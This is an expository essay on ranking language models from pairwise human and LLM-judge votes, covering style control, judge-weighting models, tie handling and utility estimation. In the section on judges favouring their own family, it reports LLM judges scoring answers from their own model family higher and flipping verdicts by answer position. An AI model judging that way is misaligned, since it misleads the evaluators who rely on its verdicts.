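*Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) introduced *style control* when some visitors were wondering why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in four features to the regression that ranks the models: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

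The length coefficient is identified here because each model has a single score, while the length of its answers varies. Arena measures the length gap as a share of the two answers' combined length, so an answer twice as long as the other has a gap of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Suppose models A and B each win half of their battles when their answers are equally long, but A wins 62% when its answer is twice as long. Their controlled scores are equal because they win equally often at equal length. The log-odds of A winning rise from 0 to about 0.5 over a gap of 1/3, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Fixed scores alone could not produce both win rates. If each model's answers never varied in length, the analyst would again have to separate taste from quality by assumption.

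But an identified length coefficient may reflect quality rather than bias. A could win 50% of battles at equal length and 62% when its answer is twice as long because voters reward length for its own sake. It could also get these results if voters don't care about length, but A writes twice as much when it has found a more complete solution. If A writes the longer answer in half of its battles, its ordinary win rate is 56%, and style control lowers it to 50%. This removes an unfair advantage if voters reward length itself, but if they reward completeness, it removes quality that they correctly noticed. The same votes could also come from a model that writes long answers mainly to coding questions and is better at coding.

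So reading the coefficient as bias requires assuming that, for a given model, longer answers are no better than shorter ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from the factors that lead a model to write more, although someone would still have to decide whether the extra text was useful.

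A second leaderboard shows that this assumption can be a problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes side-by-side votes that users cast during ordinary chats. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Scale AI also controlled for loading time, and found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate a long wait with more thorough work, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. One plausible explanation is that slower answers sometimes are more thorough. Controlling for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. If the extra time made its answers better,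 part of that drop came from removing a real difference in quality.

Evaluators also have to choose which features count as style. Arena later added emoji count and tone to its style controls, using an LLM to sort tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to visitors who ask the chatbot to insult them as a joke. A harsh tone is part of doing that task well, so removing its effect would remove part of the answer's quality. In August 2025, Arena returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores as the default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

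### Whether a liking for format is an error

Every correction so far rests on the assumption that the feature shouldn't count, but whether it should depends on what the judge had to decide. The judges of the Moon accounts had to pick the "more accurate and complete" one. An empty clause doesn't make an account more accurate or complete, so choosing an account for its empty clauses is an error. Visitors to Arena have to pick the answer that best fits their needs. Someone reading on a phone may need a short answer, and someone comparing prices may need a table, so for them format is part of the preference.

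A vote count doesn't show whether a rater preferred an answer's presentation or mistook it for a sign of better content. One way to tell is to ask whether the rater would vote the same way after learning that both answers had the same content. A rater who finds a table easier to use probably would, but one who took a confident tone as a sign of extra evidence probably wouldn't.

Some evidence suggests that many disagreements between judges are about priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. They left two judges out of the main comparison because of severe position bias. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. For one home workout request, the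 judges split 11 to 8 over which answer was better. But all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found the other answer more insightful.

Correctness was an important exception to the average. Judges who chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Those questions often have a right answer, so some of these judges must have been mistaken. A disagreement about whether a date is correct should be treated differently from one about whether to value detail over brevity, even if both produce the same split in votes.

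Cao and colleagues also found that no single correction for length would suit every standard. The preferred answers tended to be the longer ones in Nectar but the shorter ones in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. An analyst who removes the effect of length from both datasets applies a third standard, in which length never matters.

A leaderboard's ordinary score estimates which model voters prefer when each model writes in its usual way, while its style-controlled score tries to estimate which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. The ordinary score is probably more useful to someone who will use a model without changing its style. A company that plans to impose its own house style may want the style-controlled score, but testing the models with that style would be safer, because having to write briefly may hurt some models' answers more than others'.

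### Models that also score the judges

Another approach tries to find out which judges to trust. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model for crowdsourced comparisons, gives each rater an honesty parameter η, the probability that the rater reports a comparison the right way round instead of flipping it:

P(rater picks A) = η σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η) σ(s_B − s_A)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with η = 1 picks A 73% of the time. With η = 0.9 this falls to 68%, with η = 0.5 the rater chooses at random, and with η = 0 the rater picks A only 27% of the time. Votes from a rater with η = 0 are still useful, because the analyst can reverse them.

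*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) uses a similar idea. It assumes that each pair has one true order and that each annotator reverses it with a fixed probability. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the true orders and re-estimating each annotator's probability of reversal. For example, if an annotator who reverses 10% of orders prefers A, and two who each reverse 40% prefer B, the odds still favour A by (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, assuming they were even beforehand.

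LLM judges seldom reverse the order on purpose, but some are much worse than others at noticing small differences. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, therefore give each judge k a *discrimination* parameter γ_k, which multiplies the score gap:

P(judge k picks A) = σ(γ_k(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is higher by 1, a judge with discrimination parameter γ = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with γ = 1 picks it 73%, and one with γ = 0.2 picks it 55%. Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that votes identify the scores and the discrimination parameters, provided that the models don't all have the same score. The analyst has to fix the scale of the scores as well as their level, because doubling every score and halving every γ leaves the vote probabilities unchanged.

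The analyst also needs to fix the direction of the scores. Reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the vote probabilities unchanged, but makes the worst model the best and implies that every judge prefers worse answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues rule this out by requiring γ to be positive. This is reasonable, but it means that the direction of the scores depends on the analyst's assumption that judges tend to prefer better answers.

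Weighting judges can help a lot if they differ only in how reliably they detect differences in the same quality. In simulations of such judges, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals covered the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated, while the judge-aware model's coverage stayed close to 95%. Xu, Tan and colleagues also had ten LLM judges compare answers from an early Chatbot Arena dataset. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than Claude-v1, at 0.728 against 0.725, and their confidence intervals were almost identical.

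The method can't detect a taste that all the judges share. In the earlier example, the plain answer has quality 2 and the elaborated one has quality 1.5. If three judges, with γ of 2, 1 and 0.5, all have a bias of 1, they pick the elaborated answer 73%, 62% and 56% of the time. The model fits these votes perfectly with a score of 2 for the plain answer and 2.5 for the elaborated one. It also gives the most weight to the first judge, which picks the worse answer most often.

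A fourth judge with a γ of 1 and no bias would pick the elaborated answer only 38% of the time, while the other three favour it. Because γ has to be positive, the model fits this judge's votes best with a γ close to zero, which treats them as noise, so the only unbiased judge has almost no influence. "Reliability" in these models means agreement with an order that the judges share, and we can't tell from the votes whether that order comes from quality or from a common taste.

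Weighting human raters by γ has the same drawback as filtering out unusual voters. A rater who prefers short answers when most prefer long ones would get a low γ and count for less in a score meant to represent the whole population.

### When judges favour their own family

Tastes that differ between judges are easier to detect, because the analyst can hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, but each judge saw answers from another model in its family.

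Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not isolate favouritism, because the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 62.0% and the other families' answers 46.0%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. These figures make the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest, so a perfectly fair judge would also have favoured Qwen's answers and given Yi's less support than the others.

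Awuni and colleagues instead compare how different judges score the same family. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1% on average, and in both cases the family's own judge gave 7.6 points more. This made Yi's weak answers look average. All four judges scored their own family higher than the other judges did, by 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7.

Judges may favour answers from their own family because they find them familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found each answer, and answers from its own family were about twice as probable per token as those from other families. Including this measure in the regression reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism, since the answers a judge finds predictable might also be better. But on 248 comparisons where two human annotators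 agreed, including their verdict in the regression left the same-family effect essentially unchanged, which suggests that the judges weren't just recognising better answers. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they saw, however, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Position bias was stronger still. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random errors can't explain this, because a judge that picks a stable favourite with probability p each time would give different verdicts in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of comparisons, about as often as a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. Awuni and colleagues counted each reversed comparison as a tie. This cancels the effect of position but also discards any family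 preference in those comparisons, so the measured lifts may be too small.

These effects are large enough to change results. Compared with a panel of one judge from each family, a panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. A panel of only Qwen judges changed 22.1%, and one of only Gemma judges changed 58.3%, mostly because of position bias.

Balancing the panel prevents one family from having more judges that favor it than another. It can't make the panel neutral, because Awuni and colleagues' method measures each judge against the other three. If all four judges preferred Qwen's writing style, the results would count that preference as quality, and only evidence from outside the panel could reveal the error.

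## Telling noise, indifference and lasting disagreement apart

A rater who votes against the majority may have chosen carelessly, had no preference between the answers, or wanted something different from other people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an ordinary vote count can't distinguish these possibilities, but that two changes to the questions raters answer can.

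### Three populations behind a 50–50 vote

Their model describes one pair of answers, A and B, to one prompt. On any occasion a rater may prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference, which they call a non-binary response. A rater's preference can vary between occasions, so each rater has a lean, m, the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. A rater who prefers A on 70% of occasions, B on 20% and neither on 10% has a lean of 0.5.

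Three numbers then summarise the population. The average direction, μ, is the mean lean. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across raters. The non-binary share, α, is the average probability of having no preference. τ is zero when all raters have the same lean, however much each rater's votes vary, and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them always prefer A and half always prefer B.

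Many studies let raters choose only A or B. The model assumes that a rater with no preference then picks at random, as if tossing a fair coin. Those votes split evenly, so the vote probability is

P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so anonymous forced choices identify μ alone, however many of them a site collects. For the other two numbers they only set limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

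The first limit holds because a rater who has no preference 30% of the time can't have a lean stronger than 0.7 in either direction, and the same is true on average. The second holds because a lean's size is at most 1, so its square can't exceed its size. The mean of m², which equals μ² + τ, therefore can't exceed 1 − α. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every combination inside these limits is possible. Identical raters give τ = 0, raters who never change their answers give the largest τ allowed, and mixtures of the two give everything in between.

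When the vote is 50–50, μ is zero and the possible values of α and τ form a triangle. Its three corners are very different populations:

| Population | τ | α | Forced choice | Same rater asked twice | With a tie button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is guessing | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | Changes answer 50% of the time | 50% A, 50% B |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | Never changes answer | 50% A, 50% B |
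| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | Changes answer 50% of the time | 100% ties |

The guessers in the first row think they see a difference each time, so they don't press the tie button, but the answer that looks better to them changes from one occasion to the next.

Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. If A gets 62% of the votes, μ is 0.24, but τ could be 0 if every rater picks A 62% of the time, or 0.94 if 62% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. It could also be that nobody prefers B, with 24% of raters always picking A and the other 76% indifferent. The indifferent raters choose at random, which adds 38 points to A's share and brings it to 62%.

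### Asking twice, and allowing a tie

Persistent disagreement shows up when the same person judges the same pair twice. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The product of two votes is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the rate of disagreement is (1 − average product) / 2. Two raters drawn at random vote independently, which makes their average product μ². Two votes from one rater with lean m have an average product of m², and across all raters this averages μ² + τ. Therefore

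D(different raters) = (1 − μ²) / 2

D(same rater) = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

τ = 2 × [D(different raters) − D(same rater)]

If two different raters disagree 45% of the time and a rater asked the same question twice changes their answer 20% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.5. The 45% also implies that μ is about ±0.32, so the winner gets about 66% of the vote.

These figures fit a population in which 70% of raters lean towards the winner, 30% lean towards the loser, and every rater follows their lean 89% of the time. They also fit one in which 46% always prefer the winner, 14% always prefer the loser, and 40% are indifferent and choose at random. Repeats can't distinguish the two populations, because a rater who changes their answer may have a weak preference or none.

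With a tie or abstention button, an evaluator can measure α, the share of raters who press it, and μ, A's share of all responses minus B's. This doesn't give them τ, because raters who guess and raters split into two equal, firm camps both produce 50% for each answer and no ties. To measure all three, the evaluator needs both repeated judgements and a tie option.

The obvious estimate of τ is the average product of the repeated votes minus the square of the average ordinary vote. This is too low on average by exactly (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of ordinary votes, because chance errors in the average vote tend to increase its square. In the example with τ = 0.5, the estimate would average 0.41 with ten ordinary votes, but with 500 it would be too low by only 0.002 on average. Saravanan and colleagues remove the bias by replacing the squared average μ̂² with (nμ̂² − 1)/(n − 1).

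Chance variation is a bigger obstacle than bias. Even with 64 repeated pairs of votes, the estimate of τ in this example has a standard error of about 0.1, and sites such as Arena usually have only one vote on any pair of answers. The formula for τ uses only a difference between two rates, so it also works for averages over many prompts. An evaluator could show each of 1,000 pairs of answers to two raters and later ask one of them again. This would give two overall disagreement rates, one between raters and one between the same rater's two votes. Twice the gap between these rates would estimate the average τ, but it would not show which prompts divide people.

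Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on simulated votes about 360 invented prompts. A third of the prompts had mostly noise (τ and α both 0.02), a third had substantial persistent disagreement (τ = 0.35) and a third had many non-binary responses (α = 0.35). Each group had the same set of values for μ, so sorting the prompts from 512 forced choices each did no better than chance. When repeated pairs were added, up to 64 of them, the method identified the prompts with persistent disagreement but confused indifference with noise. When votes with a tie option were added instead, it identified the indifferent prompts but confused disagreement with noise. It reliably sorted all three groups only when both were added. Because the simulated raters followed the model exactly, the test checks the algebra and gives an idea of sample sizes, but it can't show that people behave as the model assumes.

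### When the second answer depends on the first

The assumption most likely to fail is that a rater's two answers are independent once we know the rater's lean. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. If all raters are purely guessing, they should contradict their own first answers 50% of the time. If they remember and repeat their first answer on half of the pairs, the rate falls to 25% and the formula gives τ = 0.5, the same value as in the worked example, even though there is no lasting disagreement.

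People may remember less than this suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI answers, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one in 200 trials. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked, so people can remember something about their choice even when they don't notice the swap.

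A longer delay weakens memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which makes τ too low if the aim is to measure preferences at one moment. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a substantial delay and reversed the order of the two answers. Reversal suits that study because its raters scored how similar the answers were, which shouldn't depend on order.

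Reversing the answer order when a vote is repeated causes a problem for preference votes. If every rater picks the left-hand answer and the site assigns sides at random, different raters disagree half the time. Repeating the votes in the original order then changes none of them and gives τ = 1, while reversing the order changes all of them and gives τ = −1, which is impossible for a variance. Drawing the order at random again for the repeat gives the correct value, zero.

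### How often raters agree with themselves

Few preference studies ask anyone the same question twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could easily be due to chance.

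The remaining 32% includes people who moved to "about the same", so it isn't purely a reversal rate. If all 32% were reversals, the average τ in such a task could be at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36, because two randomly drawn raters can't disagree more than half the time on average. We can't calculate the actual value from this study because each person judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pair.

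Other evidence is thinner or less direct. One rater in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, judged a single conversation again after several weeks and repeated 60% of their pairwise choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied scores out of 100 instead of votes, using PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%).

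Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as preferences that the rater constructed on the spot. In one such case, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, and the answer could seem balanced or evasive. These proportions don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent.

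Both kinds of wavering look like noise in the μ, τ, α model, but the distinction still matters for averaging. If someone weighs balance against evasiveness differently each day, the average over many days is a meaningful weak preference. But the average may reflect only how they use the scale if they have no opinion, for example about a greeting.

Removing inconsistent raters can also bias the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of the link between consistency and higher scores, since a person who rates nearly everything 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Even so, the remaining raters are stricter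 as a group than the original raters were.

### What a tie contains

Raters may press the tie button for different reasons. One may find the two answers equally good. Another may find one answer more accurate and the other kinder, and be unable to decide which matters more. A third may object to the question and refuse to choose. A slight improvement to one answer should win the first rater's vote, but probably not the votes of the other two.

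Saravanan and colleagues show that using one button for all these responses identifies only their total, while using a separate button for each also identifies their shares. Arena separates one of them with its "both are bad" option, but a rater who can't compare two good answers still has to call them a tie or pick one.

Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether the difference was worth reporting,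 and a measure that counts every mismatch equally would make these raters look more divided than they were.

A tie does not necessarily mean that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena battles, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 judged very easy and 35% more likely on those it judged highly objective, but were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. If both models can name the capital of France, for example, a tie on that question reveals little about which is better at other tasks.

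The usual scoring counts a tie as half a win for each side. If A wins 40 votes, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, A scores 60%, or 67% if the ties are ignored. Tang and colleagues found that ratings which ignored ties predicted later battles 1–3% better in relative terms, even though the predictions had to include ties. That favours ignoring ties for ranking ability. For estimating how often users would notice a difference between two models, it is better to report the ties separately.

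Forcing raters to choose doesn't avoid these problems, because undecided raters may not choose at random. Suppose 38% of raters prefer B and the other 62% have no preference. If the undecided raters all pick A because it is longer, A gets 62% of the forced votes even though nobody prefers it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced votes don't identify even μ when nobody knows how undecided raters choose.

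### Why raters disagree, and what averaging does to each cause

Even a well-measured τ doesn't show what people disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human judgements with three to five raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which they expressed only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. One pair could have several causes.

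Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because no rater judged the same pair twice. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, raters may disagree because they have lasting, opposite tastes in length, or because they all waver between wanting detail and wanting a quick answer.

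A rater's record across many different pairs can help tell noise, indifference and lasting disagreement apart. Someone who picks the shorter answer in 45 of 50 pairs probably prefers short answers. In one case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated variation due to ambiguous items from variation due to individual labellers, and found that stable differences between labellers accounted for much of the disagreement.

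*Underspecified tasks* contributed to about a fifth of the diverging pairs in both collections. For example, when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described itself in the first person and the other displayed a command line. Averaging votes on such a pair estimates what share of raters read the request each way, which matters little to the person who wrote it and knew what they meant. The remedy is to clarify the prompt or, as Arena does, let its author vote.

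*Response style* was the largest class. Length played a part in 38% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. If these preferences are stable, the average correctly describes how the raters divide, and how the target population divides if the raters represent it. But a developer who gives everyone the style that won a 60–40 vote will disappoint 40% of users. The developer could instead let users choose.

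*Refusals* were common in MultiPref, where 20% of diverging pairs involved two different ways of declining a request, but rare in HelpSteer2. For refusals, a majority vote may be the wrong rule even if the count is accurate. A developer may decide that a model should refuse whenever a substantial minority thinks answering would be dangerous. A 70% vote for complying doesn't settle whether that policy is right.

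*Errors* played a part in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Collecting more votes helps when each rater misses a mistake only occasionally, but not when most raters lack the knowledge to spot it. If only 30% of raters know that a date is wrong, the wrong answer can win 70% of the votes however many are collected. Raters who don't know the date will probably miss the error again if asked twice, so their mistake will count towards τ as if it were a difference in taste. A fact-check would correct their mistake. A similar problem arises when raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from someone who reads it as "supportive".

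Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use LLM judges. They found that a judge picked a winner about as often when human preferences diverged (73.8% of such MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Removing divisive prompts keeps the judge's preferences from deciding questions on which people differ, and it makes sense for a benchmark of general ability. But a ranking meant to describe what a population prefers would lose the prompts on which the choice of population matters most.

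They also suggest that an ideal judge would call divided cases ties. This would stop the judge from taking sides, but it would give the same label to a population split into two firm camps and a population that is indifferent. Reporting the estimated shares that prefer each answer and that have no preference would distinguish the two.

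## Goals that need several votes from each person

Average utility, the mix of rater types and the fair representation of minorities depend on facts such as how much a choice matters to people and whether those who dislike one leading model also dislike the next. If each person votes only once, vote probabilities give only the share of people who prefer each answer, so they can't determine any of the three, however many people take part.

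### When the winner of the vote has lower average utility

Suppose that, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, 70% of people gain 0.2 from using model A instead of B, while the other 30% lose 0.6. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04, so B has the higher average utility. If each person votes by their own Bradley–Terry formula and picks A with probability σ(5 × gain), where the slope of 5 sets how quickly their votes become predictable as the gain grows, then people who gain 0.2 pick A 73.1% of the time and people who lose 0.6 pick it 4.7% of the time. A therefore wins with 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of the votes.

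A wins because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 0.6 is three times a gap of 0.2, but it moves a person's vote probability only 45 points from an even split, compared with 23 points. A would also get 52.6% in a population where everyone gained about 0.021 from it, and there A would actually be better on average. One vote per person isn't enough to distinguish the two populations.

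With a slope of 1, the curve is nearly straight over this range, so A gets only 49.1% of the votes and the vote agrees with the average. Noisier voters can therefore produce a more faithful ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers in which halving the slope reverses the top two by win rate without changing anyone's utilities.

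*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows how a vote-only ranking can lose utility, using a population in which every pair of models ties. Suppose the slope is 5 and 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special model and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80.1% get 0 from the special model and 0.1 from each of the others. The special model then wins 0.199 × 99.3% + 0.801 × 37.8%, or 50%, of votes against any other model. The other models tie with each other because everyone is indifferent between them. The special model has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but the votes don't show which model is special. If there are many models, any rule for picking a winner from the votes will almost certainly miss it.

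Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best available average utility and the average utility of the chosen model *distortion*. They prove that with one vote per person and many models, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β is the slope. At a slope of 5 this is 2.53, so even the best rule can end up with about 40% of the utility that was available. A rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves this bound. It picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat the pick on average. Ranking by win rate, as Arena's method in effect does, has a worse guarantee. These are worst cases, however, and they don't show how much utility real leaderboards lose.

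The same bound holds with several votes per person for any rule that rarely picks a model that loses to every other model head to head. Most people would want a voting rule to avoid such a model, but it can have the highest average utility, as B does in the first example, so a method that aims to maximize average utility must sometimes pick it.

One vote from each person can be enough if gains are spread evenly on both sides of their average, because the option with more votes then also has the higher average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes a form of symmetry in how utilities vary between people. The first example breaks this assumption because it sets many small gains against a few large losses. Someone would also most want to know the average utility in this situation.

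### Recovering the average from repeated votes

If a person could cast unlimited independent votes on the same pair, the log-odds of those votes divided by the slope would equal the person's gain. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how few votes are enough. They sample many *contexts*, each a person with a particular task, and collect *d* votes on one pair of models in each.

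The obvious method is biased. It estimates the gain in each context from the share of votes that A won, moves any estimate outside the possible range of −1 to 1 to the nearest limit, and averages the results. With a slope of 1, a person who gains 1 from A, the maximum, picks A 73% of the time. If this person votes four times, three or four wins give an estimate of 1, two wins give 0, and fewer give −1. The average estimate is 0.64, because errors can only lower it when the true gain is at the upper limit. Adding more such people brings the result closer to 0.64 rather than to the true value of 1.

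The bias can reverse a ranking because it shrinks some gains more than others. In one of Aiyer and Shao's invented populations, one model leads by 1 in 33.9% of contexts, and its closest rival leads by 0.49 in the other 66.1%. The table shows the result each method would give with unlimited contexts.

| Method | Gain of 1 | Loss of 0.49 | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | −0.49 | 0.015 |
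| Cut-off estimates, 4 votes each | 0.64 | −0.35 | −0.015 |
| Cut-off estimates, 8 votes each | 0.73 | −0.41 | −0.025 |
| Harmonic estimates, 4 votes each | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.001 |
| Harmonic estimates, 8 votes each | 0.98 | −0.49 | 0.010 |

The harmonic estimates use the sums H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H_0 = 0. If A wins W of the d votes, the estimated gain is

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

Four wins out of four give H_4 − H_0 = 2.08, and three out of four give H_3 − H_1 = 0.83. With a slope of 1, the first figure is more than anyone can really gain, but this makes up for the people whose votes understate their gain. The formula works because the log-odds of a probability p can be written as an endless sum:

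ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p^k is the chance that A wins k votes in a row, which an analyst can estimate without bias from k or more votes. The harmonic formula's average exactly equals the first d terms of the sum, so the only error is the omitted tail, which shrinks geometrically as d grows.

This greatly affects the number of votes needed. To separate two models whose average utilities differ by ε, the cut-off method can need votes per context in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the gap quadruples the number. The harmonic method needs votes per context in proportion to log(1/ε), so halving the gap adds only a fixed number. In the invented populations, shrinking the gap from 0.015 to 0.002 raised the votes needed per context from 512 to 24,576 for the cut-off method and from 4 to 12 for the harmonic method.

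Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the logarithm. If a person picks A with probability p, any particular sequence of d votes with W wins for A has probability p^W (1 − p)^(d−W), which is a polynomial of degree d in p. Two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d therefore produce the same distribution of votes. But log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so average utility can favour A in one population and B in the other. The earlier pair of populations that both gave A 52.6% is an example with d = 1. As d grows, the largest gap in average utility that the votes can fail to reveal shrinks geometrically, so the number of votes needed from each person grows logarithmically as the gap to be detected shrinks.

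A randomized version reduces the number of votes further. For each context, the platform draws a random number K, usually small, and stops after K votes. For each k up to K, the method adds 1/k to the estimate if A won all of the first k votes and subtracts 1/k if B won them all. It divides each of these terms by the chance of reaching k votes, to compensate for sessions that stopped earlier, and then divides the sum by the slope. The average number of votes per context stays constant however small the gap between models, and never exceeded 2.24 in the invented populations, although some contexts still need many votes. The estimates are noisier, so this method needs more contexts.

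Both methods need more votes from each person as the slope β rises. In a version of the randomized method with no upper limit on K, the average number of votes must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 at a slope of 1 but 149 at a slope of 5. In the first example, with a slope of 5, the harmonic method still favours A by 0.013 with four votes each. It favours B by 0.002 with eight votes and gets close to the true margin of 0.04 for B only with about thirty (0.034). Cut-off estimates happen to get that example right with four votes, so the harmonic method's advantage is its guarantee, and it doesn't do better in every case.

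Aiyer and Shao also tested the methods on simulated voters based on Arena data. They sorted prompts into 30 clusters, fitted Bradley–Terry scores in each, and turned the scores of five models into utilities with averages 0.005 apart. With Arena's mix of clusters, one vote per context was enough to recover the right order. The cut-off method failed only when the researchers shifted the mix at least 90% of the way towards one designed to mislead it. It then needed 96 votes per context, while the harmonic method needed 4.

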